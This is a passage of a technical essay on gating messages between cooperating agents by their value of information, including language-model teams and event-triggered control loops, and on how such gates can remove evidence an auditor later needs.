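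One test of the rule uses two agents trying to meet on a ten-by-ten grid, where moves often fail. The agents head for the midpoint between their last known positions. They can exchange positions and set a new meeting point, but each exchange carries a penalty. After each exchange they apply the same rule again, so they may communicate many times even though each calculation assumes they won't. A larger penalty makes them wait longer. If moves succeed 40% of the time and the agents start five squares apart, they exchange positions at step 4 when the penalty is 1, and at step 9 when it is 10.

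The rule worked well when the penalty for sending messages was low. With moves succeeding 20% of the time and a penalty of 0.1, the agents' average loss was 63.8, against 62.9 for agents that could exchange positions at every step without penalty. The rule did less well when the penalty was high and moves were reliable. With a penalty of 10 and a success rate of 80%, the loss was 22.2, against 21.1 for agents using a hand-tuned rule that led them to exchange nothing.

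*Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (Becker, Carlin and colleagues, 2009) identified two errors behind results like this. The first is that each agent assumes the others will never start a conversation. In the paper's example, a couple is cooking dinner, and Alice goes to the shop while Bob starts on the rest of the meal. A myopic Bob would keep phoning to ask whether something had gone wrong, although Alice would call him if it had.

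The paper also gives a numerical example. Agent 1 finds sample A or sample B, each with a 50% chance. Agent 2 is already on its way to collect an A, and the team earns 12 if the samples match and 2 if they don't. If agent 1 finds a B, telling agent 2 gains 10, so agent 1 will do so whenever a message costs less than 10. Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 found, and calculates that asking would gain 5 on average. When a message costs 4.5, agent 2 always asks, and the team's expected net reward is 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. When a message costs 5, agent 2 stops asking. Agent 1 then sends a message only if it finds a B, which happens half the time, so the expected net reward rises to 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. The team can do better at the higher cost only because it was using messages badly at the lower one.

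The pump team could make the same mistake if B could ask for a reading. B would calculate that readings are worth 4 per shift and cost 2, and would ask every time, raising the loss back to 8. If B took A's gate into account, it would infer that A's silence already rules out a strong warning, the only reading that would change B's action.

Two agents can also both count the same benefit. In another example from Becker and colleagues, agent 1 calculates a net gain of 2 from communicating in one of its states, and agent 2 calculates a net gain of 1 from communicating in one of its own. But both totals include the same gain of 4, which occurs when the agents are in those states at the same time. If both follow their calculations, the team gets 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, worse than if neither ever communicated.

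The second error is to compare sending now only with never sending, which ignores the option of waiting. For example, an agent may report a finding immediately, when waiting one step could have let it and a teammate share both their findings in a single exchange.

Becker and colleagues corrected both errors by choosing the agents' communication rules jointly and looking a few steps ahead. In simulations of Mars rovers and imaging satellites, the simple myopic rule performed worse than the corrected one, and in the satellite case the researchers traced this to too much communication. The corrected rule still isn't guaranteed to be optimal, because the agents' other actions come from a plan that assumes they will never communicate.

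A myopic rule can be good enough if most messages are clearly worth sending or clearly not. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026) simulated search-and-rescue teams with a weak radio link. An agent sent a message only if its estimated value exceeded the expected burden of delivering it. In one version, the agent estimated this value by predicting where its teammates would go with and without the message. By that measure, 38% of the candidate messages about evidence or intentions had no value. Teams with this gate met the same mission targets as teams with the best of 38 tuned fixed schedules, while using the radio link 1.2 to 8.5 times less.

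The estimates didn't have to be accurate. Rezazadeh and colleagues prove that if an estimate is wrong by some factor, the decision can change only when the true value is within that factor of the price. In their simulations, the savings mostly remained even when estimates were typically off by a factor of seven. The strong warning from the pump is worth 40 and costs 2, so A would have to underestimate its value twentyfold for the gate to wrongly withhold it. However, the proof covers only errors that multiply the true value, so it doesn't cover cases where a worthless message is given a positive value. If A mistakenly estimates the chance of a fault after a weak warning at 25% instead of 15%, it will value the message at 25 − 20 = 5 and send it for no benefit.

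### A language model that prices its own questions

Language-model agents don't come with a table of fault rates, so *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets the probabilities from the model itself. Its agent must decide whether to ask a user about an unclear request or go ahead. This is the same calculation from the receiver's side, since the agent has to value an answer before knowing what it will be.

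The agent goes through these steps before each question:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a few candidate questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. It imagines receiving each answer in turn and estimates the probabilities again.
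5. It works out how good its best action would be after each answer, averages the results, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.

If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts. The rule is myopic because it values each question as though it were the last.

One of the tests was a guessing game with two levels of stakes. Identifying an animal from 100 possibilities was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a patient's illness from 15 was worth 10. In two example games, each question took 0.05 points off the score. The agent stopped after eight questions about the animal, with the right answer, when another question was worth no more than the deduction. A rival method, which stops once the model is 90% confident regardless of the stakes, asked 17 questions and gave the same answer. With the patient, the rival stopped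 at question 9 with the wrong diagnosis, while the agent continued to question 13 and got it right.

The method did well overall, but not uniformly. Using GPT-4.1 with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on a total that works out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis. The best confidence threshold scored 11.49, but asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient scored 14.40. With a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 9.10, against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, so they must be counting small shortfalls like the one at 0.01 as matches.

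With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results depended heavily on the price:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

The last row shows that the model's estimates were off. With accurate probabilities, the agent would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it would do at least as well as if it asked nothing. It did worse, which suggests that it overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses, where each correct answer counted for ten times as much. Both models are now well behind the best available, and a newer one might estimate better. But a gate built this way can only be as good as the model's probabilities,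 and a model that underestimated the value of information would stay silent when it should speak.

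## Why a message worth nothing to the team can matter to an auditor

The gate on the pump withholds 200 weak warnings in every 1,000 shifts because they wouldn't change whether B runs the pump. An auditor who arrives after a breakdown has other decisions to make, such as whether to replace the sensor, change the gate or compensate a customer. The definition of value stays the same but now applies to the auditor's actions and losses, so a warning that was worth nothing to the team can be very useful to the auditor.

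### Forty faults after silence

The 40 faults on the 900 silent shifts look alike in the channel log, which has no message from A before any of them.

| A's reading | Silent shifts | Faults | Share of silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak warning | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| Normal | 700 | 10 | 25% |
| Total | 900 | 40 | 100% |

Suppose the auditor has to find out whether A had a warning before a particular breakdown. With only the channel log and the rates in the table, the auditor does best by answering "yes" every time, which is wrong in 10 cases out of 40. If a wrong finding counts as a loss of 10, the auditor loses 2.5 per breakdown on average. With A's readings the auditor would lose nothing, so the readings are worth 2.5 per breakdown to the auditor, even though the team made the same decisions without them.

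Information theory gives a measure of the auditor's doubt that doesn't depend on what a wrong finding costs. The uncertainty in a 75/25 split is

0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) = 0.81 bits.

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the auditor is close to guessing about each silent fault. The example also understates the auditor's difficulty, because it supplies the fault rates. Someone with only the channel log couldn't have compiled the table, since the log contains no weak warnings to count. A local log of A's readings would remove the doubt without any extra messages.

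### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. Suppose an auditor has one record and tries to imitate a second, using only the first record and random numbers. If the imitation has the same statistical relationship to the facts as the second record, the auditor loses nothing by not having the second record. If no such imitation is possible, the auditor's record is worse than the second for at least one decision.

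The exact version, as Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, sets it out, starts with a finite list of states of the world. A table P describes a record: its entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the record reads j when the true state is i. A second table Q describes another record in the same way. Q is a garbling of P if there is a table of probabilities M, with every row adding up to 1, such that

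PM = Q.

M describes how to imitate Q using P by giving the probability of turning each reading of P into each reading of Q. These probabilities can't depend on the true state, because the person doing the garbling doesn't know it. The theorem is that such an M exists if and only if P allows an expected loss at least as low as Q does in every decision problem, whatever the decision-maker believed beforehand. So if no such M exists, P does strictly worse than Q in some decision problem.

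One direction is easy, because anyone who has P can make the imitation and then act on it. The converse took longer to prove. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved it for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein settled it for records with finitely many possible readings, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) points out that the theorem also holds when the probabilities of the states are fixed in advance, provided none of them is zero. This matters for an audit because the auditor can't choose how often pumps fail.

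In the pump example, let the state be A's reading. A full record shows which of the three readings A had, while the channel log shows a message after a strong warning and silence after the other two. Anyone with the full record can produce the channel log by replacing every weak and normal reading with "silence". No M can reverse this, because silence looks the same whether the reading was weak or normal. There must therefore be a decision for which the channel log is less useful than the full record. One is the auditor's finding about the warning. Another is the team's own choice if stopping the pump costs 12 instead of 20, since B then needs the weak warnings.

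The theorem guarantees only that at least one of these decisions exists among all conceivable decision problems. That decision might interest nobody, and a given audit question may not be one of them. If the auditor asks whether B stopped the pump each time A sent a warning, the channel log and the pump's operating record are enough to answer the question, and the weak warnings are irrelevant. If the auditor asks who last serviced the pump, A's readings don't help either. Whether a gate has removed evidence has to be worked out for each question.

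Accountants have argued over a similar problem for decades. Investors use a company's accounts to decide where to put their money, and owners use them to judge how well managers have looked after it (stewardship). According to Eierle and Schultze (2013), in *The role of management as a user of accounting information*, Gjesdal showed in 1981 that these two purposes can require different information. But they also report that Bushman and colleagues found in 2006 that the two overlap in practice. Earnings figures that carried more weight in valuing a company also tended to carry more weight in setting managers' pay, and simple changes to Gjesdal's assumptions made the two needs coincide.

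Conflicting interests cause much of the trouble in accounting. Eierle and Schultze give the example of an employer who wants a driver to slow down and sets the speedometer to read 20% too high. The driver slows down but has a worse instrument for every other decision on the road. The pump example involves no such conflict, because A and B share one loss and neither has anything to hide. The auditor loses evidence only because it asks a different question from theirs. Still, the finding of Bushman and colleagues is a reason not to assume that the team's needs and the auditor's usually diverge. A team and its auditor may want mostly the same facts, and only measurement can show how often a gate withholds one that an audit needs.

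### Putting a number on the loss

Blackwell's theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, while Ao and colleagues give an amount, for a decision-maker who reports a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one. Under logarithmic scoring, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Measured in bits, the loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 1 if it is one half, and very large if it is near zero.

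Let Y be the answer, H the full information, and M whatever remains of H after communication. Ao and colleagues prove that

(lowest expected loss with M) − (lowest expected loss with H) = I(Y; H | M).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the information H adds about Y once M is known. Under this scoring, the best report is the true probability, and its expected loss equals the remaining uncertainty about Y. The difference between the two losses is therefore the amount by which H would reduce the uncertainty of someone who already has M.

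Ao and colleagues take Y to be the team's own target, such as the correct action or label, and don't discuss audits. Using the formula for an audit is an extension of their work, but the proof allows it, because it needs only that Y has finitely many possible values and that M comes from H without any further clue about Y. Let Y be whether A had a warning, H be A's reading and M be the channel log, and consider only the silent breakdowns. The reading settles the question completely, so the loss is the full 0.81 bits. Other questions about the same gate give other amounts:

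| Question | Loss from having only the channel log |
|---|---|
| Should B run the pump, if stopping costs 20? | None |
| How likely is a fault on this silent shift? | 0.04 bits per silent shift |
| What did A read on this silent shift? | 0.76 bits per silent shift |
| Did A have a warning before this silent breakdown? | 0.81 bits per breakdown |

The top two rows are both about faults, but only one shows a loss. After silence, the chance of a fault is 4.4%. Knowing the reading would improve this forecast by changing it to 15% or 1.4%, but B runs the pump either way because both figures are below 20%.

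The formula applies only when M comes from H alone, which limits the questions it covers. If Y is whether the gate malfunctioned, H can't be just A's reading, because a malfunction changes the channel log without changing the reading. H would also have to include the gate's inputs and outputs.

If an agent summarises its reading in a message and someone later summarises the messages for the auditor, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, and neither loss can be negative.

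Ao and colleagues tested how much information is lost when agents pass messages along a chain. They gave language models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the questions directly. When one agent saw the question and a second had to answer from the first agent's message, accuracy fell to 41.2%. It was 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. o4-mini fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% with three agents.

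The design of the test explains much of this drop. The later agents never saw the question, whereas agents in a real team usually share at least the task description. The first agent also had instructions to analyse the question but not answer it, so the last agent had to pick a letter from a commentary. Exam questions aren't planning tasks, and both models are now old. The experiment shows that a message can lose most of what the next agent needs, but it gives a poor estimate of how much ordinary teams lose.

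In another version, each agent passed on four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. On 50 questions with three agents, accuracy was 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. The versions differ in more than format, because an agent that gives a probability for each option has in effect answered the question, which the prose version forbade. The probabilities are a good basis for choosing an option but contain no reasons. An auditor could well find the prose more useful, since it would at least show what the first agent took the question to be about.

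All these limits apply to someone who makes the best possible use of a record. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of inequality to argue that a team can't outdo a single agent with the full context. According to *PACE* (2026), the bound applies in practice only if both designs have the same reasoning-token budget and the single agent doesn't reason worse as its context grows. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) likewise finds that short messages help when the benefit of cutting redundant context outweighs the loss of information, and that stronger models gain less from the cut.

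An auditor may also struggle with a long record, and could do better with a short channel log than with full transcripts on questions that can be answered from either. But even a skilled auditor could not recover the weak warnings from the channel log.

### A summary that answers one question

Chu and Shen use the same quantity to measure what a team loses when its agents share probabilities instead of facts. In the connector example, both estimates of 50% are accurate, but the team still loses all the relevant information, which is 1 bit. In the harder version of the task, both Qwen models reported their probabilities exactly, so the 16 wrong answers out of 60 came from sharing probabilities instead of facts, not from bad estimates.

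Chu and Shen also checked whether the formula predicts how much worse a real model does. Two agents each saw a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code, and the digits were informative only in combination. Chu and Shen varied the reliability of the sensors and the code to create nine settings, with predicted losses from 0 to 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every setting.

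The smaller Qwen3.5-9B didn't follow the prediction as well. Across three settings where the predicted loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074 nats, the measured loss rose from 0.150 to 0.375, even with invalid answers excluded. The model's probabilities were miscalibrated, and it also made mistakes when it had all the facts. The formula gives the loss due to the format, which a weak model's errors can hide. The tasks were synthetic and had known probabilities, which few real audits will have.

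Probability reports are sometimes enough. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, a machine is monitored by three instruments that are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Combining the three agents' probabilities and correcting for shared evidence, so that it counted only once, gave the exact chance of a fault for all 32 patterns of readings.

But suppose the team records only that combined figure, and a technician later wants to know which instrument disagreed with the other two. If two instruments indicate a fault, the third doesn't, and there is no other useful evidence, the combined probability is 70% whichever instrument disagreed. The figure preserves all the information the readings gave about the machine, but it leaves the technician with three equally likely candidates for the instrument to check.

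*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* defines a message's useful content in this narrow way, as whatever makes the rest of the sender's knowledge irrelevant to the receiver's best next action. For the pump, that is a single yes or no on whether there was a strong warning. A team could meet this standard in every message and still leave an auditor without the evidence behind its decisions.

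An operator also can't solve the problem by keeping whichever record contains the most information. Rauh and colleagues describe a case with three possible states and two clues, where the decision-maker may look at only one clue. One clue provides 0.66 bits about the state and leads to an average reward of 0.375. The other provides only 0.31 bits but leads to an average reward of 0.5. The first clue's extra information is mostly about a state in which no action earns a reward. Similarly, a larger log can be less useful for answering an auditor's question.

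### Does an audit need only what influenced the action?

A defender of the gate could reply that a message nobody received can't have caused anything. The weak warnings didn't affect B's decision to run the pump, so an auditor doesn't need them to explain that decision.

This is correct for the receiver's reasons. B could act only on what reached it, and a list of A's readings might mislead an auditor into thinking B had seen them. The channel log is the better guide here, particularly because an agent's behaviour may not reveal that it lacked information. In some of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had to tell another which table entry to look up. Qwen3.5-9B made 18 errors in these exchanges, and in every one the request had never reached the agent giving the final answer. In 17 of them that agent still reported a probability of 0 or 1, as if it knew the answer, so only the message record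 shows that it was guessing.

Negligence is different, because it concerns information that someone had and failed to pass on. In 30 of the 40 silent breakdowns, A had a reading that put the chance of a fault at 15%, and in the other 10 the reading put it at 1.4%. The 30 cases don't prove that anyone was at fault, because stopping the pump is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 20%, and the auditor should judge the decision by the risk at the time, not by the breakdown that followed. But the auditor can't do that without knowing which kind of case it is. This matters to the operator too, because in 10 cases A had no warning to give and the operator can't prove it from the channel log.

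The channel log also omits near misses. No fault followed 170 of the 200 weak warnings, but a maintenance team would still want to know about them. Suppose the pump wears, so that weak warnings double to 400 and normal readings fall to 500. The channel log still has 100 messages and 900 silences. If the risk attached to each reading stays the same, breakdowns after a silence rise from 40 to about 67. A's readings would have shown the wear earlier, but anyone relying on the channel log learns of it only from the extra breakdowns.

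Chu and Shen's results include another kind of near miss, in which agents omit a required detail but still reach the right answer. When Qwen3.5-27B agents discussed whether a product met an order's requirements, 40 of the 60 transcripts left out the temperature that the order required, but only seven answers were wrong. At least 33 transcripts therefore lacked the temperature and still led to the right answer, in some cases because another mismatch settled it. A review of only the wrong answers would miss most of these omissions.

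The objection is weakest when the auditor has to judge the gate itself. A gate withholds a message because it predicts that the message won't improve what the receiver does. To check that prediction, the auditor needs the withheld message, or at least the information it would have contained.

Suppose the pump has 60 silent breakdowns in 1,000 shifts instead of 40. The chance of a fault after a weak warning may have risen from 15% to 25%. In that case, B should stop the pump after weak warnings, each of them is worth 5 to the team, and the gate should not withhold them. Alternatively, the chance of a fault after a normal reading may have risen from 1.4% to 4.3%, in which case B should carry on as before and the gate is working properly. Either change would produce the same channel log and the same number of breakdowns, so an auditor would need A's readings to decide whether to change the gate.

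Chu and Shen could make this kind of judgement because they had kept each agent's private evidence, along with the prompts and message limits. In all seven cases that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong, a fact that the researchers had listed as needed was missing, and the model got the same cases right when it received every fact. The researchers traced the omissions to the message limit. The first agent to speak could use 21 tokens, and its three relevant facts would have taken 19, but its instructions advised it to send no more than two facts. An auditor with only the messages would have seen an agent leave out an important fact and might well have blamed the agent.

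## How little information a control loop needs

For machines that follow simple equations, control engineers have proved exactly which information the best possible gate never sends. Nobody has yet proved that the gate on a real team of language-model agents withholds the right messages.

The plant is the machine or process under control, such as a tank of water or a pendulum on a moving cart. A sensor measures the plant, and a controller chooses an input, such as a flow or a force, to keep the plant near a target. The sensor sends its measurements to the controller over a link that uses energy, money or network capacity. The plant's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn.

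### The data-rate theorem

A linear plant can be split into modes, each of which multiplies by a fixed factor λ at every step if the controller does nothing. A mode grows if the magnitude of λ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The data-rate theorem says that a controller can keep the plant stable only if the link carries, on average, more than

R = Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the modes with |λᵢ| of at least 1. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved one version of it, and Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, proved another for plants with random disturbances.

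An example shows where the formula comes from. If a mode doubles at each step and the controller can place its value within an interval 8 units wide, one step later the interval is 16 units wide. A single bit, indicating which half contains the true value, brings it back to 8, so one bit per step is just enough to offset the doubling. If random disturbances also widen the interval by 1 unit per step, one bit per step leaves it at 8.5, then 9, and so on without limit. An extra bit every tenth step is enough to stop this growth.

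A mode that triples at each step needs more than 1.58 bits per step, and a mode that halves needs none. The mode that halves doesn't reduce the bits needed for other modes, so a plant with one mode that doubles and one that halves still needs more than one bit per step. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (Tallapragada and Cortés, 2014) applies the same reasoning to several variables at once, where b bits can at best shrink the region of possible states to 1/2ᵇ of its volume. It also derives the data rate a plant needs to recover at a chosen speed.

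The formula assumes the designer has an exact model of the plant. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives separate limits for plants whose parameters are uncertain. An auditor would need the model too, because a logged bit meaning "upper half" can't be interpreted without the interval it divides.

### When to send a packet

The theorem limits the number of bits but doesn't cover when to send them. An event trigger, the control engineer's version of a gate, is a device beside the sensor that transmits only when a condition is met. Tallapragada and Cortés point out that researchers working on event triggers mostly try to minimise the number of transmissions and let each one be infinitely precise.

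Soleymani, Baras and colleagues (2021), in *Value of Information in Feedback Control*, take this approach. They look for the trigger and controller that together minimise

Φ = (1 − λ)R + λJ.

In this formula, R is the average number of packets per step, with each packet weighted by its penalty. J is the regulation penalty, an average of the plant's squared deviations from its target and the squared control inputs. λ, which is unrelated to the modes above, sets how much regulation matters relative to packets.

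The trigger and the controller each estimate the plant's state. The trigger's estimate uses every measurement, while the controller's uses only the packets that have arrived. The difference between them is the mismatch, ẽₖ at step k. The trigger can calculate it exactly, because it has a record of every packet sent and every input the controller applied. It then works out

VoIₖ = ẽₖᵀ Aₖᵀ Γₖ₊₁ Aₖ ẽₖ − θₖ + ϱₖ

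and sends a packet if the result is zero or more. The terms are:

- Aₖ is the matrix that moves the plant's state forward by one step. It appears because a packet takes one step to arrive.
- Γₖ₊₁ is a matrix that converts the mismatch into extra regulation cost. A mismatch that wouldn't change the controller's input adds nothing.
- θₖ is the price of a packet in units of regulation cost. It equals the packet's weight times (1 − λ)/λ.
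- ϱₖ is the expected later cost after staying silent now, minus the expected later cost after sending now.

Unlike the value of a message in the pump example, VoIₖ is net of the penalty for sending the packet. Its last term also accounts for all the later chances to send, which a myopic rule leaves out.

Soleymani, Baras and Hirche (2018) had proved a weaker result in an earlier paper with the same main title. Their controller ignored anything it could have inferred from silence, and their solution was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither the trigger nor the controller could do better by changing its rule alone. A different pair of rules could still do better, as the pump example showed.

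The later proof removes both limitations. It starts with a pair of rules that is already the best possible and replaces them piece by piece, without ever raising the total loss:

1. It rewrites the trigger's rule to depend on the surprises in the measurements and not on the controller's inputs. The loss stays the same.
2. With this trigger, the controller can't influence the mismatch. Its best policy is therefore to act as though its estimate were the true state.
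3. It replaces the trigger with a symmetric one, which treats a surprise of +3 like a surprise of −3. The new trigger is silent equally often, but its silences are concentrated where the surprises are small. The mismatch is then no larger on average, for the same number of packets.
4. Given that controller, the VoIₖ rule does at least as well as any such symmetric trigger.

Since the starting pair was the best possible, the final pair must be equally good. The proof assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and a link that delivers every packet after one step with negligible rounding error. It also assumes that the trigger and the controller both have the correct model of the plant and the same cost weights.

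Even then, an exact VoIₖ takes a lot of computation. *Foundations of Value of Information* (Soleymani, Baras and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible mismatches into a grid, which has 100 million points at every step for four variables with 100 values each. Dropping ϱₖ leaves a short formula that provably does better than sending a packet at every step.

The same work simulates a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. In one run of 500 steps, about five seconds, the trigger sent 13 packets and kept the pendulum much steadier than a fixed schedule that sent more. The pendulum's model has one unstable mode, which grows by about 5.7% per step. By the data-rate theorem, stability alone requires about 0.08 bits per step, or 40 bits over the run. Thirteen packets of four 16-bit numbers would contain 832 bits, so a record with very few packets can still hold many more bits than stability requires.

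### A temperature that never triggers a packet

Consider a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level, using a pump whose bearing can overheat. Let x₁ be the water's deviation from its target level and x₂ the bearing's temperature above normal, in degrees. From one step to the next,

x₁ becomes x₁ + u + noise,

x₂ becomes 0.9x₂ + noise,

where u is the controller's input. The regulation cost is x₁² + u² per step, so it leaves out the temperature. Well before the end of a run, the entry in Γ for the water level works out at exactly 1 and all the other entries are 0. If a packet costs 4, the short formula becomes

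VoIₖ ≈ (level mismatch)² − 4.

| Level mismatch | Temperature mismatch | VoIₖ | Packet sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | No |
| 1 | 40 | −3 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

The bearing can be 40 degrees hotter than the controller's estimate without triggering a packet. The exact rule behaves the same way, because in this example ϱₖ also depends only on the level mismatch. A safety inspector would want to see that temperature, but leaving it out of the trigger is correct for this objective.

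Adding the temperature to the regulation cost would still leave the temperature's entry in Γ at 0. The controller has no control input that cools the bearing, so receiving the temperature wouldn't change what it does.

The result changes if heat affects the water level. Suppose each extra degree lowers the level by 0.03 units per step. A temperature mismatch of 40 would then count for about 8 by itself, twice the penalty for sending a packet, so the trigger would send one immediately. Much of what an overseer cares about may affect the task in this way and so be recorded without anyone planning for it.

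The loss is also limited because each packet in this model carries the trigger's estimate of the whole state. A packet triggered by the water level also includes the estimated temperature. The channel log therefore contains complete snapshots with gaps between them.

Whether the snapshots are enough depends on how long an event leaves a trace. If the noise in the water level has a standard deviation of 0.5, the trigger sends a packet about every 20 steps. Suppose a bearing heats up by 40 degrees just after one packet and keeps 90% of its excess heat at each step. By the next packet, it will appear in the log as only about 5 degrees above normal. If it kept 99% instead, the next packet would show it about 33 degrees above normal, and an inspector would almost certainly notice.

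The gaps can also differ between parts of a system. *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints* (2026) covers several plants that share a network, each with its own penalty for communicating. If two plants are otherwise identical, the one with the higher penalty should wait for a larger mismatch before sending a message, so its record will contain fewer messages.

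### Leaving variables out of the packet

The tank's packets also include a temperature that the controller never uses, which an engineer who counts bits instead of packets would question. In *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) work out which information a controller can do without. LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian, which describes the same kind of plant, cost and noise as before.

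They set a limit on the regulation cost and minimise the directed information from the plant's states to the control inputs. At each step, this is the information that the new input carries about the states so far, beyond what the earlier inputs already carried:

I(x → u) = Σₜ I(x₁, …, xₜ; uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁).

The best design has three parts. A "virtual sensor", which may be just software, reads the full state, adds noise to some combinations of its variables, and passes on only those. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model, estimates the state from this output. The controller then acts as though the estimate were correct. Tanaka and colleagues prove that no other design, linear or not, meets the same performance requirement with less directed information.

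They tried the method on a randomly generated plant with four variables:

| Limit on regulation cost | Numbers the virtual sensor passes on | Directed information (bits per step) | Upper limit on bits per step for the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3 | 6.13 | 9.40 |
| 40 | 2 | 3.27 | 5.78 |
| 80 | 1 | 1.60 | 3.36 |

The last column follows from a formula they quote for the gap between directed information and the length of actual messages. As the limit on regulation cost loosens, directed information falls towards 1.17 bits per step, the minimum in the data-rate theorem.

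At a cost limit of 80, three of the four dimensions get no bits. The remaining dimension is a weighted mixture of all four plant variables. Because the variables influence one another, the Kalman filter or an auditor with the same model can still estimate each of them from a series of the mixture's values, though less precisely than from the full state.

In the tank, the temperature and the water level don't influence each other. If their noise is independent too, the virtual sensor would pass on nothing about the temperature, and the occasional snapshots would disappear. Nobody could recover the temperature from the messages, although a local log at the sensor would still contain it.

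An auditor who has only the control inputs faces a related problem, because this design limits what those inputs reveal about the plant. The inputs still have some value as evidence, because they affect the plant. Tanaka and colleagues don't minimise the part of the information shared between inputs and states that comes from this effect. For example, someone who sees the controller open a valve can still predict that the water will rise.

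*Minimum Rate for Partially Observable Linear Systems with Side Information* (2026) extends this line of work to controllers that have some measurements of their own. The link then needs to carry only the information missing from those measurements. To find out what information such a controller had, an auditor would need the controller's measurements as well as the channel log.

### What carries over to language-model agents

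The tank result carries over to language-model agents because it requires only a gate that scores messages by their effect on the task. The idea of trading information against performance also carries over. Yang and colleagues define the lowest loss a sender can achieve when its message can depend on at most a given amount of information about the receiver. But they assume the sender knows how likely each message is to fail with each kind of receiver.

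Some of the control theory applies directly when a language model supervises a physical plant. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a framework in which the model occasionally adjusts targets, limits or triggering thresholds while a fast conventional controller keeps the plant stable. The model's response time acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost packet. A hallucination acts as a disturbance because it corrupts information instead of erasing it. If the effect of hallucinations is bounded, existing methods can limit the damage. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

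No known equations describe how a team of agents writes software or handles orders, so Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, assume some. They represent each agent's belief as a list of numbers and assume that each round of messages replaces it with a weighted average of the agent's own belief and its neighbours' beliefs. Software connects every agent to every other while they disagree strongly, then switches to a ring, which uses fewer tokens. They use the rate at which disagreement shrinks and the number of tokens used per round to calculate a token budget that guarantees the agents reach agreement before it runs out.

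The guarantee covers agreement but not accuracy. Under the paper's assumptions, the team's average belief never changes. If four agents put the chance of a fault at 10% and the fifth, which has read the sensor, puts it at 90%, all five will settle close to 26%. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas also tested their method on live language-model teams that planned software designs, and found the predicted trade-off between agreement and token use. This supports the model as a guide to token use, but it doesn't show that real agents average their beliefs this way.

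Language-model teams also lack an agreed cost function. The tank's designers can write what they want to minimize as x₁² + u², but nobody has a comparable formula for a good software design or a fairly handled complaint. A gate for such a team has to use a substitute, and proving the gate optimal for that substitute is only weak evidence that it serves the real goal.

The gate can't calculate the mismatch either. An event trigger can reproduce the controller's estimate exactly, but an agent can't do this for another language model's interpretation of its messages. Chu and Shen separate three requirements for communication: the format must preserve the necessary information, the sender must select the right evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. The model of Soleymani and colleagues meets the first and third by construction, leaving only the decision of when to send, but all three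 can fail with language models.

In the control model, an auditor who has the packets, the inputs and the plant's equations can recalculate the controller's estimate at every step, including the silent ones. To check whether the trigger followed its rule, the auditor would also need the sensor's measurements. A language model has no equation that turns the messages it received into what it believed, so an auditor can't work this out from the channel log.

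Messages between language-model agents usually don't contain full snapshots either. For example, a request that passes the Minecraft gate leaves out most of what the agent has observed. A language-model team's channel log can therefore have the same gaps as an event-triggered record, but without complete snapshots between them.

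## What silence reveals to someone who knows the rule

A gap in an event-triggered log can be evidence. If a sensor sends a packet whenever the mismatch reaches a known limit, and no packet arrives, the mismatch must have stayed below that limit. Control engineers call this the signalling effect. Trimpe (2016), in *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation*, calls what the receiver learns this way "negative information".

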